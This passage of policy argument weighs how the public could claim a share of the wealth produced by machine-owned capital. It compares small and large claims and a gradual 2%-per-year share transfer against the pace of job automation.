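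No legal form would protect the public from a ruler who commanded a robotic army and didn't care about the law. If owners had less power than that, a small claim would be safer than a large one, just as the vote is safer when voters ask for little. However, taking only 1% of output would leave owners with nearly all the capital and the influence that comes with it. A much larger public stake would reduce that influence, but owners would have far more reason to fight it before it took effect.

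Building the public's stake slowly would soften owners' opposition, but machines might replace most workers before the stake was large. If companies gave the public 2% of their shares each year, the public would take 35 years to own half of them. If machines replaced most workers after ten years, the public would own about 18% and would have to rely on the law, or on owners' goodwill, for the rest.
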